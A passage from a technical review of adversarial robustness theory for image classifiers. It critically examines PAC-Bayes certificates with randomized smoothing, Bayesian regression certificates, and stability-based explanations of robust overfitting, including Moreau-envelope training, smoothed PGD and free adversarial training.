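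Both papers use $n$ in the inner inversion in their main text but $J$ in their appendices, as the argument requires. With $n$, the inversion would add only about one point here. Neither paper specifies which version produced its plotted bounds, so these could be several points too low.

### Training for a low bound

The posterior is a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight. Since $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ has no closed formula, training minimizes a looser bound that is easier to differentiate:

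$$\left(\sqrt{\hat L+c}+\sqrt c\right)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the adversarial training loss, with the usual classification loss in place of the 0–1 loss. At each step, the algorithm draws one set of weights and averages the network's output over four noisy copies of each image. It attacks this average with ten-step PGD and then updates the means and variances. In practice, it multiplies the KL term by 0.1. The certificate remains valid despite these shortcuts because it holds for every posterior.

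The prior's mean comes from training on separate images. Mustafa and colleagues also tried several prior variances and dropout rates (dropout switches off random units during training). Choosing among priors using the bound's own data would require a union bound, but even 1,000 candidates would add only about 7 to the KL divergence.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The table shows the two main set-ups, both of which use input noise with $\sigma=0.5$ and a training attack that grows to an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.

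| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2 | 13 |
| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
| Parameters | 4.8 million | 41 million |
| Images used to train the prior | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Images used for the posterior and bound | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Dropout rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Mustafa and colleagues plot the bounds against the attack radius but do not tabulate them. They report non-vacuous bounds on both data sets, only slightly above the certified error, which is the fraction of test images that the network misclassifies or fails to certify at the given radius. With ten classes, though, a non-vacuous bound shows that the network has learned something only if it is below about 0.9, the risk of always giving the same answer.

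The radii may also be smaller than they look. Mustafa and colleagues standardize the images, which multiplies differences between CIFAR-10 colour values by about four. If they measured the radii after this step, a radius of 1 corresponds to about 0.25 on the usual 0–1 scale.

The CIFAR-10 network has more than eight times as many parameters as the MNIST network, yet the gap between the bound and the certified training error is about the same for both. Mustafa and colleagues take this as evidence that KL divergence measures complexity better than parameter count does. But the bound depends heavily on the learned prior. Without it, the CIFAR-10 posterior did no better than random guessing. Without dropout, the prior reached almost zero training error, but the posterior stayed at around 50%. Removing the KL penalty from training improved the certified training error but made the bound vacuous.

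Adversarial training improved certified robustness with little effect on the generalization gap, which surprised the authors. Stronger training attacks improved the bounds at large radii but worsened them at radii below 0.2. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.25 improved the bounds at small radii, but they collapsed at radii of 0.7 and above. Certification could not extend much further at this noise level, because even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the confidence limit allows a radius of only about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8.

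Mustafa and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks without input noise, and smoothing them afterwards gave poor certificates. When they attacked unsmoothed networks with PGD, the errors were consistently higher than the certified errors of smoothed networks. This comparison is convincing because PGD gives a lower bound on the unsmoothed networks' adversarial error, while the certified error is an upper bound for the smoothed networks.

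### Why noise in the weights is not enough

Mustafa and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to smooth the inputs. Consider a linear model with score $\theta\cdot x$, labels $y=\pm1$ and loss $\max(0,-y\,\theta\cdot x)$. An $\ell_2$ attack lowers the correct label's score by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, so the adversarial loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \varepsilon\|\theta\|-y\,\theta\cdot x\big).$$

Normal noise $u$ in the weights leaves the average score unchanged but makes the weight vector longer on average. By the triangle inequality, the average of $\|\theta+u\|$ and $\|\theta-u\|$ is at least $\|\theta\|$, and it is usually larger. Since the loss is convex, its average under noise is at least $\max(0,\ \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta+u\|-y\,\theta\cdot x)$. With 3,072 inputs, $\|\theta\|=1$ and noise of size 0.03 in each weight, the typical length rises to about 1.94. The same attack then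 moves the score almost twice as far. (The proposition in the paper gives an explicit size for the increase in six or more dimensions, but its formula is positive only from 16.)

This shows that weight noise causes a problem, but it doesn't show that input smoothing solves it. Smoothing never changes the predictions of a two-class linear classifier, because symmetric noise is equally likely to push the score up or down. The certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary, so smoothing measures the classifier's robustness without increasing it. The evidence that smoothing makes deep networks more robust comes from the experiments.

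### The limits of the guarantee

The certificate bounds the risk of a procedure that draws a network from $Q$ and then smooths it. The bound applies to the average risk over networks, so a single network may have higher risk. One could instead use a majority vote of the smoothed networks, but the usual factor of two would raise a bound of 0.4 to 0.8. The workshop paper lists the restriction to randomized networks as a limitation and cites earlier work on certificates for deterministic shallow networks.

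The guarantee also covers only $\ell_2$ attacks. An $\ell_2$ certificate would need a radius of about 1.74, with pixel values scaled to 0–1, to cover every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $8/255$ on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is about 1.6. Certifying a radius of 2 would take about 218,000 copies for each image and network, even if every copy got the same label.

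Sampling already requires a lot of computation. With 300 networks and 10,100 noisy copies of each of 15,000 images, the CIFAR-10 certificate takes about 45 billion classifications. Training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Anyone who uses the smoothed classifier must also classify many noisy copies of each new input. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues propose less conservative confidence intervals and use Lipschitz continuity to tighten the certificates, but they note that a gap between certified and measured robustness persists.

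### Certificates for Bayesian linear regression

Linear regression needs no noisy inputs, because the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the model considers the observed label. For normal label noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$, its adversarial version is

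$$h(\theta;x,y)=\frac{\big(|y-x\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma_y^2).$$

The numerator is the adversarial squared loss whose kinks Xing and colleagues studied. The robust posterior's density is proportional to $P(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i h(\theta;x_i,y_i)}$. This posterior is the distribution that minimizes the expected total adversarial loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, the same trade-off that appears in a PAC-Bayes bound.

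This loss has no upper limit, so the theorem needs assumptions about the data. A linear rule with parameters $\theta^*$ and normal noise must generate the labels. The inputs must have mean zero and an average squared length of $s_x^2$. The prior is normal with mean zero, and its variance $\sigma_P^2$ must be below $\sigma_y^2/(2(s_x^2+\varepsilon^2))$. The bound then consists of a part computed from the training data, the term $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, and a constant:

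$$\frac{c(D-1)+1+s_x^2\|\theta^*\|^2/\sigma_y^2}{1-c},\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_P^2(s_x^2+\varepsilon^2)}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs to the model.

The constant doesn't shrink with more data, and it can be large. The paper's simulation uses $D=5$, $\sigma_y^2=1/9$, $\|\theta^*\|^2=0.5$ and $\sigma_P^2=0.01$. With these values and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constant is 7.6 if $s_x^2=1$ and 276 if $s_x^2=5$, which is the value of $s_x^2$ for five standardized inputs. The measured adversarial losses on real data were all below 1.3. Outside a simulation, $\|\theta^*\|$ is unknown, so computing the certificate also requires assuming an upper bound on it.

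The printed bound also contains an error. Its term for the fit to the training labels has a factor of $1/k$ where the derivation gives $k$, with $k=1+2n\varepsilon^2\sigma_P^2/\sigma_y^2$. With these settings and 10,000 examples, $k$ is 19, so the printed term is 361 times too small.

The robust posterior had lower adversarial loss than the ordinary posterior on all seven real data sets when $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 and the prior variance was $1/D$. On Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish, adversarial loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218, while ordinary loss rose from 1.159 to 1.173. Several of the other improvements were smaller than the variation between runs. With a prior variance of 0.01, the ordinary posterior had slightly lower adversarial loss on two data sets.

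### A vote with noise in the weights and inputs

In the smoothed majority vote of Jin and colleagues, the noise in the weights and the noise in the input are both normal and have the same size $\sigma$. They certify that the label stays the same within a radius of

$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.95$ in a two-class problem, this gives a radius of 0.64, compared with 0.82 from the formula of Cohen and colleagues. The larger radius is also valid for this vote because the weight noise doesn't depend on the input, so one can average over it first and then apply the argument about flat boundaries. Each input has its own radius, which is zero when the top two labels are equally frequent.

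Their PAC-Bayes theorem also limits $\sigma$, because the noise must not move the scores by more than a fraction of the margin $\gamma$. For a network with $d$ layers of $H$ units and inputs of length at most $B$, the largest permitted noise is roughly

$$\sigma\approx\frac{\gamma}{256\,dB\sqrt{H\ln(8dH)}\,(s_1s_2\cdots s_d)^{(d-1)/d}},$$

where $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$. For four layers of 32 units, as in the MNIST experiment, with $B=10$, $\gamma=1$ and all spectral norms equal to 1, this is about 0.000007. The certified radius at $p_A = 0.95$ would be about 0.000008. The KL divergence would be at least 46 billion, which makes the bound on the error greater than 3,000 with 60,000 training images.

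The proof also contains a mistake. One lemma bounds how far noise in the weights and inputs can move the output, but this bound is zero when there is no weight noise, even though input noise alone can change the output. The missing term is small in this example, so a corrected theorem would probably give similar values.

In their experiments, Jin and colleagues choose the largest noise that lowers accuracy by about 2% on MNIST and 5% on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, rather than using the theorem's $\sigma$. The theorem does motivate a penalty that lowers the spectral norms by reducing correlations between the network's outputs under noise. These correlations are computed as if the network had no activation functions. The penalty adds at most 3.3% to training time in their measurements, and they report modestly larger certified radii on all four data sets.

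## Does instability explain robust overfitting?

Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected generalization gap equals the average change in the loss on an example when another example replaces it in the training set, so a gap always comes with this kind of instability. If a network has a robust gap of 50 percentage points, leaving an image out of training makes an attack on it 50 points more likely to succeed, on average. The open question is why adversarial training is so sensitive to single examples. Xing and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to kinks in the adversarial loss, and Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the size of the perturbation. Two later papers attribute it to the sign function in PGD and to the practice of finishing each attack before updating the weights. Each explanation implies that a different change to training would help.

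### How the decline varies with ε

Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained PreActResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They fixed the learning rate at 0.01 to match their theorem and used $\varepsilon$ of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger $\varepsilon$. The decline was roughly proportional to the number of steps $T$ at 2/255 and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large $\varepsilon$. Their upper bound contains a term of order $\varepsilon T$ and their lower bound a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt T$, so they take the curves as support for the theory.

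This is weak evidence about the cause. An upper bound only limits how large the gap can be, so it would also have been consistent with no decline. Other explanations also predict worse overfitting at larger $\varepsilon$, including the larger spectral complexity that adversarial training produces. The shape of the curves adds little, because accuracy can't fall forever, so a fast decline has to flatten out and look like $\sqrt T$ whatever caused it. Xiao and colleagues also report no error bars.

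The timing is a bigger problem. In the other experiments, the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The convex bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, and 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs. Yet robust test accuracy starts to fall only at around epoch 100, when the bound has almost stopped growing. The constants $L$ and $L_z$ may rise once the network begins to fit its training images closely. That could account for the timing, but the explanation would then depend on why the constants rise, which the theorem doesn't address.

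### An algorithm without the perturbation term

A better test is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the overfitting stops. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* introduces an algorithm whose stability bound has no $\varepsilon$ term. It keeps a second set of parameters $\bar\theta$, the anchor, and penalizes the network for moving away from it. The Moreau envelope is the lowest penalized training loss for a given anchor:

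$$M(\bar\theta) = \min_\theta\Big[\hat R_\varepsilon(\theta)+\frac p2\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2\Big].$$

The constant $p$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing $M$ over the anchor gives the same solutions as minimizing $\hat R_\varepsilon$, because at a minimum $\theta$ and $\bar\theta$ can coincide and the penalty is then zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It holds the anchor fixed and runs ordinary adversarial training on the penalized loss.
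2. It moves the anchor part of the way towards the new parameters, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \alpha p(\theta-\bar\theta)$, with $\alpha \le 1/p$.
3. It repeats this for $T$ rounds, starting each round from the current $\theta$, and returns the anchor.

Suppose first that the adversarial loss is convex. The inner problem over $\theta$ still has kinks, but the quadratic term makes it strongly convex. Replacing one of the $n$ examples changes the gradient of the average loss by at most $2L/n$. If the strong convexity constant is $p$, the minimizer then moves by at most $2L/(pn)$, even with kinks.

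The outer problem, over $\bar\theta$, is smooth. The gradient of $M$ is $p$ times the distance from the inner minimum to the anchor, and it changes by at most $p$ times the change in the anchor. With $p=1$, the envelope of $|\theta|$ is $\bar\theta^2/2$ near zero. Anchors at 0.01 and $-0.01$ both have their inner minimum at zero, so an outer step of size 0.1 moves them to 0.009 and $-0.009$. Plain gradient descent on $|\theta|$ moved the same points to $-0.09$ and 0.09.

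An outer step on shared data therefore never increases the distance between two anchors, and the replaced example adds at most $\alpha p \cdot 2L/(pn) = 2L\alpha/n$ to that distance per round. After $T$ rounds the generalization gap is at most $2L^2\alpha T/n$, which is the bound Hardt and colleagues proved for smooth losses.

This assumes that each round finds the exact inner minimum. If it misses by a distance of up to $\xi$, the bound becomes

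$$L\left(\frac{2L}{n}+2p\xi\right)\alpha T,$$

so $\xi$ must be of order $1/(pn)$. Stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of $n^2$ steps to get that close, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 images. In practice the paper recommends one pass through the data per round, which is far too short for the theorem to apply.

For neural networks, the paper replaces convexity with weak convexity. A loss is weakly convex if adding $\frac l2\|\theta\|^2$, for some constant $l$, makes it convex. Such a loss can curve downward, but only to a limited degree. Any smooth loss is weakly convex, and it stays so after taking the worst case over perturbations. An attacker can create a kink like the one in $|\theta|$, but not one like that in $-|\theta|$, which no added quadratic can make convex.

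If $p$ is larger than $l$, the inner problem is again strongly convex, with constant $p-l$. For accurate inner solutions and steps that shrink like $1/t$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{L^2T^q}{\min\{l,\,p-l\}\,n},\qquad 0<q<1.$$

The paper gives a bound of order $L\varepsilon T^q + L^2T^q/n$ for ordinary adversarial training. The new algorithm removes the $\varepsilon$ term, which the paper presents as a possible cause of robust overfitting.

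### Results with the Moreau envelope

The first experiment was a toy problem, fitting the centre of a ten-dimensional normal distribution with a loss that has kinks. As the sample grew from 10 to 100,000 points, the gap quickly went to zero with the new algorithm but not with stochastic gradient descent. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the new algorithm stopped robust test accuracy from falling late in training.

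The paper then measured accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, on CIFAR-10. It used both the standard adversarial loss and TRADES. TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for the largest change that an attacker can cause in the network's outputs $f_\theta$:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + c\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x)).$$

The constant $c$ sets how much robustness counts relative to accuracy on clean images. The extra data in the table are images labelled by another model, with seven added for every three original images.

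| Training | Standard adversarial loss | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Moreau envelope | 51.66% | 55.23% |
| Gradient descent, extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Moreau envelope, extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The algorithm adds 0.9 points with the standard loss and 3.3 with TRADES. Extra data add about 7.5 points in every case, with or without the algorithm. The paper concludes that robust overfitting and a shortage of data contribute separately to the gap, like the two terms in the bound.

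The relative sizes of the two effects don't fit the bound, though. In the convex bound of Xiao and colleagues, the perturbation term is $L_z\varepsilon n/L$ times the sample term. With $L_z = L$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and 50,000 images, that ratio is about 1,570, so removing the perturbation term should help far more than adding data. In the experiment, adding data helped more than twice as much as removing the perturbation term under TRADES, and about nine times as much under the standard loss. Either $L_z$ is thousands of times smaller than $L$, or the terms in the bound don't correspond to the parts of the actual gap.

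### Weight averaging does as well

With $p=0$, the algorithm has no penalty. It trains the network in the usual way and returns a running average of its weights, a technique called stochastic weight averaging. This technique lacks the full algorithm's stability guarantee, so comparing the two shows whether the penalty matters.

Instability does not seem to explain robust overfitting. In a separate test with TRADES on CIFAR-10, *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* reports 63.17% robust accuracy for plain averaging. Eleven other values of $p$, from 0.00001 to 100,000, gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, with no trend. The averaging itself made a large difference, with accuracy rising steadily from 56.86% to 63.17% as the weight on the old average at each update increased from 0 to 0.995.

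The paper suggests that its theory may also explain plain averaging, which is the limit of its algorithm as $p$ approaches zero. But the guarantee fails in that limit, because the main experiments set $\alpha p = 1/t$ in round $t$, so $\alpha$ grows as $p$ shrinks. For 200 rounds, 50,000 images and $L = 1$, the convex bound is about 0.0002 at $p = 1$ and 24 at $p = 0.00001$. Accuracy at those two settings was 63.86% and 63.38%.

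The results for large $p$ are also hard to understand. With $p = 100{,}000$ and a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest rate in the paper's training curves, a gradient step on the penalty would overshoot the anchor by 99 times the original distance. Training should have diverged, but accuracy was 63.41%. The paper doesn't explain how the updates included the penalty at these values.

Stability theory gives some support to plain averaging. For convex losses and a fixed step size, averaging halves the bound of Xiao and colleagues. But the halved bound still keeps growing, so it can't explain why the decline disappears. Two other possible reasons have nothing to do with kinks. Averaging tends to find wider minima, where small changes to the weights matter less. It may also act as mild early stopping, because when every epoch counts equally, half of a 200-epoch average comes from the first 100 epochs,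 before the decline begins.

### Is the sign function to blame?

The approximate-smoothness bound is the same whichever attack training uses, so it can't explain differences between attacks. Tian and Mao (2025) raise this objection in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*. They assume only that the ordinary loss is Lipschitz and smooth, with no direct assumptions about the adversarial loss, and they include the attack's properties in their bound.

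Let $\pi(x;y,\theta)$ be the perturbed input that the training attack returns for a network with parameters $\theta$. Its expansiveness is the most that this input can move, relative to a change in $\theta$ of more than some distance $c$:

$$q_c(\pi)=\sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c}\frac{\|\pi(x;y,\theta)-\pi(x;y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}.$$

At $c=0$ this is a Lipschitz constant. With a positive $c$, the ratio leaves out very small changes in $\theta$, so it stays finite even if the attack is discontinuous in $\theta$. The attack $J$ used to measure robustness can differ from the one used in training, so it has its own expansiveness, $q_{c^*}(J)$.

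Let $L_x$ be the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary loss in the input, and $d$ the number of input values. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks and step sizes of at most $1/\beta$, Tian and Mao bound the expected gap by

$$\big(L+L_xq_{c^*}(J)\big)\frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2+\frac{L_zq_c(\pi)}{\beta}\right)^t + 2L_x\varepsilon\sqrt d\;\Pr\big(\|\theta_T-\theta_T'\|<c^*\big).$$

The sum describes how two runs separate as a small difference in the weights changes the attack, which alters the next update and makes the difference grow. The last term covers the case where the two runs end closer together than $c^*$, where expansiveness does not limit how far the test attack can jump. If the test attack changes smoothly with the weights, one can set $c^*=0$, which removes the last term. For a fixed number of steps and fixed expansiveness, the bound then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, unlike Xiao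 and colleagues' bound.

The bound, however, grows exponentially in $T$. Even if the attack does not depend on the weights, the bound at least doubles at each step. With $L=\beta=1$ and 50,000 images, it exceeds 1 by step 14. For convex losses the 2 in the sum becomes a 1 and the bound grows much more slowly, but with $L_zq_c(\pi)/\beta = 0.01$ it still exceeds 1 after about 550 steps, roughly a hundredth of one pass through the data.

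The sign function jumps at zero, so a tiny change in a gradient near zero can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a pixel. When sign-based PGD is the test attack, Tian and Mao can no longer make the last term vanish. For large $n$, their bound approaches a constant of up to $2L_x\varepsilon\sqrt d$, or about $3.5L_x$ for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. They consider this difficulty intrinsic because the constant grows as training becomes more stable.

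That dependence is better understood as a weakness of the proof. An algorithm that ignores its training data is perfectly stable and has no expected gap, yet the constant is largest for such an algorithm. The term also isn't needed when the test attack finds the exact worst perturbation, because the adversarial loss then changes by at most $L$ times the change in $\theta$, however much the perturbation changes. Tian and Mao acknowledge that their result doesn't prove that the gap persists with unlimited data, and that upper bounds may not be enough to explain poor generalization.

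Their experiments are more informative. They replaced $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ in PGD with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, a smooth S-shaped function that approaches the sign function as $\gamma$ grows. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs with ten-step attacks and $\varepsilon=8/255$. As $\gamma$ fell, the generalization gap shrank on clean images and under both the training attack and sign-based PGD. On CIFAR-10, test error rose after epoch 100 with $\gamma=100{,}000$, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but not with $\gamma=10$.

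Lowering $\gamma$ also weakens the attack. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.001. With $\gamma=1$ and a step size of 2/255, ten steps move that pixel by about 0.00008, or 1/400 of the permitted radius. Training on such images is close to ordinary training, which has little robust overfitting. Consistent with this, networks trained with small $\gamma$ were still vulnerable to sign-based PGD on their own training images. Under the explanation based on $\varepsilon$, the gap should also be smaller here, since the perturbations are smaller.

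Tian and Mao ran a second set of experiments using attacks that take the steepest step under different $\ell_r$ norms. At $r=\infty$ the step is the sign of the gradient, and at $r=2$ it is the gradient scaled to length 1. The gap tended to grow with $r$ and exceeded 30 points for nearly all values of $r$ from 1.3 upwards. There was little overfitting at $r=1$, but that attack changes only one colour value per step, so ten steps can alter at most 10 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

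They attribute the trend to a lemma that gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of each step. This bound is $d$ times larger at $r=\infty$ than at $r=1$. However, they also adjusted the step sizes so that the balls of possible steps had equal volume, which makes the step size about 1,130 times larger at $r=1$. Expansiveness depends on the product of the step size and the Lipschitz constant, and the lower bound on that product is only 2.7 times larger at $r=\infty$ than at $r=1$. The lemma therefore gives little reason to expect such different gaps.

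### Updating weights and perturbations together

Farnia and Ozdaglar found that a GAN generalized better when its two networks took turns after every step, but Xing and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to adversarial training. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, tested whether it would, using a method that Shafahi and colleagues had devised in 2019 to save computation. For each batch of images, free adversarial training starts from random perturbations. It then repeats a joint update $m$ times, computing the gradients for the weights and the inputs in one calculation and updating the weights and then the perturbations by one step each. Ordinary adversarial training finishes the whole attack before changing the weights.

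For non-convex losses, batches of one image and steps that shrink like $1/t$, Cheng and colleagues bound the gap of ordinary adversarial training by a term of order $(T/n)^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}$, where $c$ sets the size of the weight steps. For free training the order is

$$\frac{T^{\lambda/(\lambda+1)}}{n},\qquad \lambda=\beta c\left(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\frac{s\varepsilon\beta}{\kappa}\right)^{m-1}.$$

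Here each attack step has length $s\varepsilon$, and the gradient with respect to the input always has norm at least $\kappa$. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the first bound stays constant as $n$ grows, while the second shrinks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that free training may generalize better because of its simultaneous updates.

The comparison is uneven because only the bound for free training assumes a minimum gradient length. That assumption limits how much one attack step can change when the weights change, both in free training and in ordinary PGD of this type. Applying the same recursion to $K$ attack steps before each weight update gives a bound of the same form as for free training, with $\lambda=\beta c(1+s\varepsilon\beta/\kappa)^K$. The faster rate in $n$ therefore comes from the gradient assumption and doesn't require simultaneous updates.

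The improvement is also tiny at realistic values. Cheng and colleagues measured gradient lengths down to about 0.001 during training. With $\kappa = 0.001$, $\beta = c = 1$, $m = 4$ and attack steps of length 0.5, $\lambda$ exceeds 100 million. After one pass over 50,000 images, the free bound is only about 0.00001% below a constant.

In the experiments, free training used $200/m$ passes through the data, so every method made the same number of weight updates. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. The attacks were $\ell_\infty$ attacks of $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 and $\ell_2$ attacks of $128/255$ on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

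| Training | CIFAR-10 training | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | Tiny ImageNet training | Tiny ImageNet test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 23.0 | 77.0 |
| One-step attack | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 23.5 | 76.5 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 23.8 | 76.2 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 100.0 | 24.8 | 75.2 |
| Free, $m=6$ | 58.8 | 47.2 | 11.6 | 99.3 | 22.7 | 76.6 |
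| Free, $m=8$ | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 65.1 | 23.6 | 41.5 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 46.8 | 23.8 | 23.0 |

On CIFAR-10, free training sharply reduces the generalization gap and raises test accuracy by up to 4.5 points. Accuracy also improved under black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, so the improvement isn't only due to gradients becoming less useful to PGD. When Cheng and colleagues varied the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images with a fixed number of steps, the gap fell faster with free training than with ordinary adversarial training, as their theory predicts.

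The Tiny ImageNet results are evidence against the explanation. With $m$ from 2 to 6, the updates were simultaneous, but the networks still fitted almost every training image and the gap was as wide as with PGD. The gap narrowed only at $m=8$ and $m=10$, where training accuracy fell and test accuracy hardly changed. These two settings also made the fewest passes through the data, 25 and 20 respectively. On CIFAR-10, most of the reduction in the gap also comes from lower training accuracy, as it did when Xing and colleagues added noise to plain adversarial training.

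Training with the one-step attack poses a further difficulty for the instability explanation. Cheng and colleagues derive a similar bound for it and expect it to generalize about as well as free training. But its generalization gap on CIFAR-10 was 42.5 points, much closer to that of PGD training than to that of free training with $m=4$.

They also applied simultaneous updates to TRADES. With $m=4$ on CIFAR-10 and the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the gap fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, while test accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.8%. With the $\ell_2$ attack on CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose from 35.6% to 40.0%. So free training can be useful, but the table compares it with PGD networks at the end of training, after robust overfitting has lowered their test accuracy. Rice and colleagues gained about eight points on CIFAR-10 by stopping PGD training early. Without an early-stopped PGD network in the comparison,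 one can't tell whether simultaneous updates help or whether free training stops sooner.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

These interventions each changed several things at once. Smoother attacks were also weaker, and free training made fewer passes. The experiments also measured accuracy, while the proofs concern the distance between two runs on neighbouring data sets. One could test the proposed mechanism directly with three training runs:

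1. Train a network with PGD and save every perturbed image.
2. Replace 500 of the 50,000 training images and train again, with the same starting weights, image order and random starts for the attacks. Attack the current network at every step, as usual.
3. Repeat the second run, but reuse the saved perturbed images wherever the two data sets share an image. Attack the current network only on the 500 new images.

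The attacks on shared images can differ between the first and second runs, which produces the $\varepsilon$ term in Xiao and colleagues' theory and the $q_c(\pi)$ term in Tian and Mao's. The third run removes this difference without changing the radius, the number of passes or the training method. The saved perturbations would weaken if the runs drifted far apart, so one would have to check the loss they cause. Ordinary training also amplifies small differences in deep networks, so one would need the same comparison without attacks as a baseline.

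If disagreement between attacks causes the instability, the third run should stay much closer to the first than the second does. The benefit should increase with $\varepsilon$ and become visible around when robust test accuracy starts to fall. If the sign function is responsible, replacing it with $\tanh$ should shrink the benefit, provided the perturbations keep the same average size. To test simultaneous updates, one would compare free training with PGD after equal numbers of passes and at equal robust training accuracy.

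The most informative measurement is the robust loss on the 500 new images. Only the second and third networks were trained on these images, so the difference between the first network's loss and theirs estimates the robust generalization gap. If that difference is as large for the third network as for the second, disagreement between attacks on shared images does not cause the gap. Larger weight norms or direct memorization of the perturbed images could still cause it, because reusing the saved images prevents neither.

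## Do trained neural networks satisfy the assumptions?

Trained neural networks mostly don't satisfy the assumptions, at least those of the stability theorems. The table lists the conditions of the main results. All of these results also assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

| Theorem | Error bounded | Loss or model | Data | Attack and training | Guarantee |
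|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, convex | Adversarial risk | Convex and Lipschitz in θ, with θ in a ball | – | Exact attack, or an extra term for its error | Expectation |
| Xing and colleagues, noise | Adversarial risk | Linear models | Gaussian inputs | Noisy inputs and parameters, small steps | Expected squared gap |
| Farnia and Ozdaglar | Adversarial risk | Smooth, and strongly concave in the perturbation | – | Exact attack | Expectation |
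| Xiao and colleagues, convex | Adversarial risk | Convex, Lipschitz and smooth | – | Steps of at most 1/β | Expectation |
| Xiao and colleagues, non-convex | Adversarial risk | Bounded, Lipschitz and smooth | – | Steps of at most 1/(βt) | Expectation |
| Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, Moreau envelope | Adversarial risk | Lipschitz and weakly convex | – | Near-exact inner solutions, steps of order 1/t | Expectation |
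| Tian and Mao | Error under a chosen attack | Lipschitz and smooth | – | Attacks of limited expansiveness | Expectation |
| Cheng and colleagues | Adversarial risk | Lipschitz and smooth, input gradient never near zero | – | Free training, steps of order 1/t | Expectation |
| Viallard and colleagues | Averaged and averaged-max risk of a vote | Two classes | Separate data for the prior and voters | Perturbations independent of the posterior | High probability |
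| Farnia and colleagues | One network's error under a specific attack | Smooth activations, input gradient never near zero | Bounded inputs | Gradient attacks | High probability |
| Xiao, Sun and Luo | One network's adversarial risk | ReLU network | Bounded inputs | Exact attack | High probability |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Average adversarial risk of smoothed random networks | Any network | Separate data for the prior | ℓ₂ attacks | High probability |

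### Smoothness, convexity and step sizes

Many image classifiers use ReLU activations, so their loss has kinks even without adversarial perturbations. For example, a single ReLU unit with weight $\theta$, input 1 and label 1 has squared loss $(\max(0,\theta)-1)^2$. Its slope is 0 for negative $\theta$ and about $-2$ just above zero.

With kinks like this, the jump $\eta$ in the bound of Xiao and colleagues would be nonzero even at $\varepsilon = 0$, and the bound would predict poor generalization for ordinary training too. They acknowledge that ReLU is not smooth but defend the assumption with results showing that very wide networks have a semi-smooth loss. Semi-smoothness limits how far the loss departs from its linear approximation but allows an error proportional to the length of the step. The stability proof needs a limit on the change in the gradient, which is a stronger condition.

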